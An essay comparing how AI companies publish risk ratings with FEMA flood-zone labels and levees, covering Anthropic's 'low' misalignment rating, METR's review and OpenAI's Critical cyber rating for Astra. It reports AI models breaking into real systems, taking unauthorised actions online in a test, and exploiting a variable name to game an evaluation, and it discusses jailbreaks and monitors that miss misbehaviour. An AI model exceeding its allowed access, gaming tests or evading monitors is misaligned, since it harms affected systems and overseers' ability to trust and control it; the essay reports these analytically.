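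In a case similar to Astra, Benzinga reports that Anthropic now acts as though its models can significantly help people make or use chemical and biological weapons, but still rates the risk from known weapons as low. On OpenAI's scale, the news would have been that the models had crossed a threshold, while on Anthropic's it is that the risk is low. Both can be fair accounts of the same situation, but they would leave readers with opposite impressions.

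A rating of the risk left after safeguards can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

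Anthropic has raised its estimate of February's risk from "very low" to "low" because the rating it published that month counted a safeguard that was still partly switched off. A flood map would understate risk in the same way if it counted a levee with a gap nobody had noticed. A rating of capability alone would not have needed correcting, because it would not have depended on the safeguard.

### METR's objection

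METR, an outside group, had already questioned another of the February ratings. It reviewed Anthropic's case on two of the four dangers and reached a different verdict on each. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model was "very low but not negligible", though it found several steps in the argument weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

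METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" for risk from automated research. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the review. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were crude, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

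The sample size alone is a serious limitation. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "no" to a question, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think "yes", at the usual 95% confidence level. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With 15 real answers, the upper limit would be 18%, so the mistake hardly matters statistically, but it is careless in a document in which Anthropic asks for the public's trust.

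METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's argument that its model was far from able to automate research fully. METR replied that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely, and that this could be dangerous too. By August, Benzinga reported, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In November, as Zinner reported, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, citing its overall rate of progress.

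METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research. People who trusted the February rating were therefore not misled, but they could not have confirmed it from the evidence Anthropic gave them.

In a February update to the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. The words "very low" do not convey that doubt.

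The review also came late. METR published it on 8 May, after Anthropic had introduced a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, in April. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when the report came out, according to The Next Web.

### One word in August

Anthropic's misalignment rating had been rising slightly before August. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for its previous models. With that qualification, Anthropic in effect improvised a tier between "very low" and "low", because the two labels were too far apart for what it wanted to tell readers.

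The two words are also easy to mix up. In June, the summary of the system card (the safety document that comes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who read the summary before the correction, and then the Risk Report of 14 August, would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase from "very low".

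Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of incidents that preceded the August increase. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems three times, because a mistake in an outside firm's test setup had connected the models to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. In both cases the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards.

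In passages quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change. This is known because Anthropic asked one of its own Claude models to review the draft and published the review, which described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

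If risk means expected harm, it makes sense to raise a risk rating even when the argument behind it hasn't changed. In an invented example, a company is 90% sure that it understands its models and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. It allows a 10% chance that it has misjudged them badly, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is 3%. The weighted average is 0.39%. A surprising incident then raises the chance of misjudgement to 30%. The average rises to 0.97%, about two and a half times as high, although the company's reasons for believing the 0.1% figure haven't changed.

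The Next Web's summary, that the change reflected uncertainty "not new evidence", is therefore slightly overstated. The incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic can predict and contain its models, even if they didn't reveal a new way for a model to cause a catastrophe.

### How the press reported the change

The best-known account was Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Rising" is a fair word if risk means expected harm, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the models had become more dangerous. Axios did not mention that Anthropic thought its argument still supported a "very low" rating, though Benzinga mentioned this near the middle of its story.

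Axios' headline also put the higher rating next to the news that Anthropic would not release Model 2, its strongest internal model. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains with no intention of releasing. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, instead attributes the decision to concern about misalignment and cyber risk, in a summary the site labels as AI-generated. Such concern may have been part of the reason, and thezvi lists danger among several plausible ones. But the database presents this explanation as something Anthropic disclosed, when the company had not said it.

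SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) correctly reported the move from "very low" to "low" but understated the danger, describing the category as covering "smaller hazards" than catastrophes such as biological weapons. In its February report, Anthropic had judged the possible harm from sabotage to be nearly as severe as that from the worst dangers it considers. SiliconANGLE's readers would have concluded that a minor problem had become slightly more likely, when Anthropic meant that a possible catastrophe had.

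The Next Web reported the new rating and explained why it had gone up, but it led with the contractor chats and argued that the missing filters were the most serious thing in the report. Indian broadcaster NDTV had done something similar in February with Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. NDTV's article included the company's overall verdict of "very low but not negligible", but its headline was *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Editors have good reason to prefer a concrete event to an adjective. In August the event was arguably more informative, because the filters had been off for eleven months and "low" could mean almost anything.

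No published poll or search data seems to show whether either announcement changed what people think. Even a well-timed poll would have had trouble showing which news caused any rise in worry about AI that summer, or whether the labels mattered at all. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's disclosure, the British institute's report, the Astra warning and the new Risk Report then followed within 16 days.

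### How low is "low"?

Research on climate reports suggests that the public would struggle with Anthropic's words even if every journalist quoted them exactly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, uses set phrases for probability and defines each with a number. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports conveyed to them.

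People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they thought "very unlikely" events were more likely than the scientists meant. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the phrase, the answers moved closer to the official meaning, and people distinguished better between the phrases. The pattern was similar across countries and languages.

If readers interpret "very low" the same way, some will imagine a chance of catastrophe of several per cent, which would be an extraordinary risk for a company to accept. They may also hardly notice a move from "very low" to "low", even if it represents a tenfold increase. The comparison is imperfect because the climate phrases describe only probability, while Anthropic's ratings also reflect how bad the harm would be. That probably makes Anthropic's words harder to interpret, since "low risk" can suggest an unlikely disaster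 or a mild one.

The larger difference is that the climate panel had published ranges for its terms. Anthropic has given no range for "low", so nobody can measure how far readers' interpretations are from its intended meaning. thezvi points out that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", which leaves the final rating "kind of vibey". thezvi would be inclined to choose "medium".

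The lack of numbers also makes it hard to check Anthropic's reasoning. The company rates the parts of misalignment risk separately, and it rates one part, the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be harmful, as "low". A total can't be smaller than any of its parts, so thezvi argues that the overall risk was always at least "low" and that Anthropic was wrong to think its arguments supported "very low". Anthropic could answer that "very low" referred only to misalignment that arises by accident. If it had defined "very low" as, say, under 0.1% a year and "low" as 0.1% to 1%, and put a rough figure on each part, readers could have settled the question by adding the figures.

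## Which lessons from flood zones carry over to AI

Hardly anyone has studied how people read hazard labels for AI, so most of the evidence comes from floods and storms. How much of it applies to AI depends on how similar the dangers are and whether people can respond to them in similar ways.

### An address and a product

A Zone AE designation describes the flood risk to a particular house, while a Critical rating for Astra describes a product that could harm people who never use it. Where those people live makes little difference to their risk from the kinds of attack OpenAI is preparing for. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists cyber disasters it plans against, including an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions.

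When harm can fall on anyone, each person's risk can be tiny while the total is large. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that seriously harms a million of the 340 million people in the United States, more or less at random. The expected harm is 10,000 people a year, which would justify a big public effort. But each person's yearly chance of harm is about 1 in 34,000, which is 1/340 of the chance of a flood at the 1% line. Few people would spend much money to reduce a risk that small, and that would be reasonable.

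People warned about a dangerous AI capability would also have fewer ways to protect themselves than homeowners in a flood zone. A homeowner can insure the house, move the boiler upstairs or live somewhere else. People can protect themselves against some hacking by updating their software and keeping backups, but they can do very little on their own about an engineered pathogen.

An extra tier helps only people who would act differently because of it, so the case for several tiers is weaker for the general public than for homeowners in flood zones. It is stronger for hospitals, banks and governments, which can take many different precautions. Voters can also use tiers to decide how strictly they want governments to regulate AI.

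### Records and judgement

FEMA has decades of river records to work from, while AI companies mostly rely on tests and expert opinion. Designing these tests and setting their pass marks takes a lot of judgement. In one of OpenAI's new tests for Critical biological ability, a model has to predict how changes to a protein affect what it does. OpenAI set a provisional pass mark of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting one "is difficult". Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI also replaced an older test, partly because some versions of the model could use the name of a variable to work out how many answers were correct.

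The evidence on Astra's hacking ability was stronger, but it still needed interpreting. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on "hardened" systems, meaning well-defended ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also solved 86 of the 226 challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These results can all be true because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences, so somebody still had to decide whether together they met the definition of Critical.

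Flood maps involve judgement too, and they are often wrong. A 2017 government review, cited by the American Flood Coalition, found that only 42% of FEMA's maps "adequately identified the level of flood risk". But people can check flood maps against actual floods. If 10,000 scattered homes sit exactly on the 1% line, about 100 should flood in an average year. If 300 flood year after year, the line is in the wrong place. Nobody can check a forecast of AI-assisted catastrophes this way, because there are too few cases.

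Cyberattacks may be the exception. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues that small attacks will probably come before large ones, and that existing reporting systems will record many of them. Companies could then estimate how much AI adds to the normal level of attacks. Since people make better decisions when they see percentages, such estimates may eventually be useful in warnings about cyber risk. A precise percentage for biological weapons would probably imply more knowledge than anyone has.

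### Several maps of moving ground

FEMA draws one official flood map for each place, while each AI company draws its own scale and places its own models on it. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all the companies together, but most discussion looks at each company's practices separately. A reader could see a reassuring label from every company and still not know the total risk. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9%.

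AI capabilities also change much faster than flood risk. More than three-quarters of flood maps are over five years old, according to the American Flood Coalition. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Hitchcock, Texas, in 2017, the town's map dated from 1983. By contrast, OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical in September. It released two more models 19 days after Astra.

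A homeowner can learn one zone label and use it for years, even if the map goes out of date. Few people outside the industry will keep track of the ratings of dozens of AI models. A public scale for AI therefore needs to stay the same while models' ratings change, and each rating needs a date. Caputo and colleagues recommend reclassifying AI systems at set points, from before training until after release. That would help the public only if companies announced the results in the same terms each time.

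### The line as the edge of danger

Almost three-quarters of the homes that Harvey flooded in Harris County, Texas, were outside the 1% line, according to the American Flood Coalition. Yet some people treat that line as the place where the danger stops, and the same mistake seems likely with AI thresholds.

AI models below a company's top threshold can also do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's tests, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High, still solved 34. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the two models OpenAI released after Astra, are also rated High. Someone who has learned from the news that Critical is the dangerous level could easily assume that these two are safe.

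No survey seems to have tested whether people make this assumption. If they do, businesses that choose and install AI models are more likely to act on it than households. A business might decide that a model rated High needs no special monitoring, much as a homeowner just outside the floodplain decides against insurance.

### Land behind a levee

The closest parallel to a powerful AI model with safeguards is a town behind a levee. A levee changes the town's flood zone without changing the river. To get a levee accredited, a community or its representative sends FEMA evidence, certified by a professional engineer, that the levee can withstand the 1% flood. If FEMA accepts the evidence, it maps the land behind the levee as shaded X, the "moderate" zone, except where trapped rainwater would collect, according to FEMA (2020). Lenders no longer have to require flood insurance in that zone. If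 the community can't supply the evidence, FEMA maps the land as a Special Flood Hazard Area, as FEMA's *Community Officials* explains.

The maps carry a notice that levees can fail or overflow, but most people hear about the insurance rule from a lender and may never see the notice.

The Congressional Research Service's *Levee Safety and Risk* notes that a flood larger than a levee was designed for can go over the top, and that a badly built or neglected levee can fail in a smaller one. Even if a levee never fails early, one that stops only floods up to the 100-year flood leaves a 1% chance each year of a larger flood. Over a 30-year mortgage, that comes to a 26% chance, the same as at the edge of the 1% zone.

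The floods that a levee fails to stop are also the worst ones. Suppose a house without a levee has a 4% chance each year of a shallow flood that costs $20,000, and a 1% chance of a deep one that costs $200,000. Its expected loss is $800 + $2,000 = $2,800 a year. A levee that stops every shallow flood and no deep ones makes floods 80% less frequent, but reduces the expected loss by only 29%. Someone who judges the levee by how rarely the house floods will think the house is much safer than it is.

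In 1999, officials said the levee at Gulfport, Illinois, a town of about 750 people on the Mississippi, could withstand a historic flood, and FEMA agreed. Some homeowners dropped their insurance and others applied to build. In June 2008, the levee burst and put the town under ten feet of water. The Associated Press reported that only 28 property owners were insured. One resident, Juli Parks, had not bought insurance because her bank no longer required it.

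Ludy and Kondolf surveyed residents behind a levee in Stockton and found them similarly unprepared. Only 20% had flood insurance, though that was far above the national rate outside the floodplain, and 13% had made any general preparations for a flood. Most of their houses are below sea level, so the water would arrive suddenly and would not drain away.

### A capable model behind safeguards

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and released it with software that blocks harmful answers and monitors that can pause a task that looks unauthorised. The OpenAI system card reports that, with its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a software flaw can be attacked. With the looser settings for vetted security workers, it completed 92%.

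OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour or catch it only after the harm is done. It also thinks any model of this type probably has some jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Four outside security firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which is encouraging, but they had limited time and attackers can keep trying.

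As with the levee, counting the attacks that safeguards stop can be misleading. Refusals may deter thousands of curious amateurs but not a few skilled groups willing to spend months looking for a way through. If those groups would do most of the damage, blocking 99% of attempts could prevent much less than 99% of the expected harm.

Like FEMA's zone, Anthropic's "low" risk rating takes protection into account, while OpenAI's Critical rating doesn't. The evidence from levees therefore gives reason to be wary of publishing only the remaining risk, since people may forget the danger that the protection holds back. But a capability rating alone can't show whether the protection works. News reports may also confuse capability with remaining risk. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* calls Critical a "threat level", although the rating measures capability,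 and its headline suggests that the safeguards have the risks under control.

Some flood maps include both the hazard and the protection in a single label. The State of Oregon's *Definitions of FEMA Flood Zone Designations* lists an "Area with Reduced Flood Risk due to Levee", and gives its flood frequency as unknown. An AI company could similarly describe a model as "Critical ability, released with safeguards". Such a label might not be enough, though, because several of the Stockton residents knew about their levee and gave it as the reason they felt safe.

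AI safeguards differ from levees in other ways, mostly to AI's disadvantage. A broken levee floods one area, while a jailbreak can spread online and work wherever people use the model. A levee break is also visible to everyone, but a filter can be off for months before anyone notices, as Anthropic's was. A professional engineer has to certify a levee before FEMA accredits it, whereas OpenAI's own leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. However, nobody can rebuild a levee during a flood, while a company can repair a filter or withdraw a model within hours.

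### Who the labels are for

An AI company could object that this matters little, because it wrote its capability levels for developers and regulators. It could argue that if the right safeguards are in place, it makes no difference whether the public can tell if High or Critical is the higher level.

FEMA has used the same defence. Its staff told Ludy and Kondolf that "It's just an insurance program", and after the Gulfport flood a senior official said the maps were for insurance, not to show that people were safe. That was true, but Parks and her neighbours had already used the map to decide whether to insure, and others had used it to decide whether to build. People will use an official label to make their own decisions if they have nothing better.

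FEMA later made separate levee maps and data to "effectively communicate risk to a broad audience", according to its guidance document *Levee-Specific Non-Regulatory Flood Risk Datasets* (2016). The agency evidently no longer thought the insurance map was enough.

AI companies have less excuse than FEMA for ratings the public misunderstands, because they announce the ratings to the public themselves. A company that wants credit for being open also has to care whether people understand what it tells them. OpenAI wrote in August that it was sharing its assessment of Astra partly to be "transparent with the public". It confirmed the rating on 1 September, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported the news to Axios readers the same day.

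The objection is partly right. Homeowners in Gulfport lost their houses without insurance, and there is no known case of a comparable loss from misreading an AI level. Most people make no decisions that depend on one. Making the thresholds read better in a headline would not be worth making them less useful to engineers. Companies can avoid that choice by keeping the technical thresholds and writing a separate notice for everyone else.

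### The Astra notice, rewritten

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September runs to well over a thousand words. It explains clearly what Critical means, describes the tests and safeguards, and tells users that Astra may sometimes interrupt their work. It doesn't say how many levels there are or when OpenAI will review the rating, and it has no advice for people who don't use Astra. A short public version might read:

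> OpenAI's new AI model, Astra, has reached Critical, the highest of three levels of hacking ability (below High, High and Critical). OpenAI is fairly confident in this rating. In its tests, Astra broke into a well-defended browser and operating system without human guidance. An outside tester also found serious flaws using Astra, but saw no successful attacks on the best-defended systems. The rating describes what Astra can do without safeguards. The public version is designed to refuse requests to write working attacks, and OpenAI monitors it for misuse. These protections could fail, and OpenAI can't say exactly how likely that is. Everyone should turn on automatic updates for their phones and computers. If Astra pauses a task, users should check what it was about to do before letting it continue. People who run computer systems should install security fixes as soon as they can. OpenAI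 will review the rating by 1 December 2026, or sooner if it finds a serious gap in the safeguards.

The evidence varies a lot between parts of the notice. The outside tester's result comes from the system card, which OpenAI published two days after its announcement. "Fairly confident" is an interpretation of OpenAI's phrase "we now believe". The review date and the advice about updates are invented.

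| Part of the notice | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The level and how many there are | In the thunderstorm survey, most people put High at the top of the scale | "Highest of three" would prevent the same mistake with AI levels |
| How certain the rating is | People understood tornado forecasts better with percentages, and climate reports better with number ranges | A description in words, with no number, would also help |
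| The risk that remains | Ludy and Kondolf found that people behind a levee underestimated their risk | A sentence saying that the safeguards could fail would correct this |
| What to do | Fewer people visited the Los Angeles Zoo on days with a smog alert, which came with simple advice | People would follow advice about AI, and it would protect them |
| The review date | None, since nobody measured whether expiry dates on terrorism alerts helped | A date would stop people relying on an old rating |

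There is decent evidence that the problems the notice tries to fix are real, but much less that its fixes work. The advice is probably the weakest part, because updating software is sensible whether or not Astra exists. A reader might fairly ask what the Critical rating has changed.

Researchers could test the notice cheaply by showing randomly chosen groups OpenAI's original, the short version, or the short version with one of its five parts missing. They could then ask people where Astra is on the scale, whether its safeguards could fail and what they plan to do. About 390 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between one group in which 50% answered a question correctly and another in which 60% did. The seven groups would need roughly 2,700 people in total, fewer than Ernst and colleagues surveyed about the words for thunderstorms.
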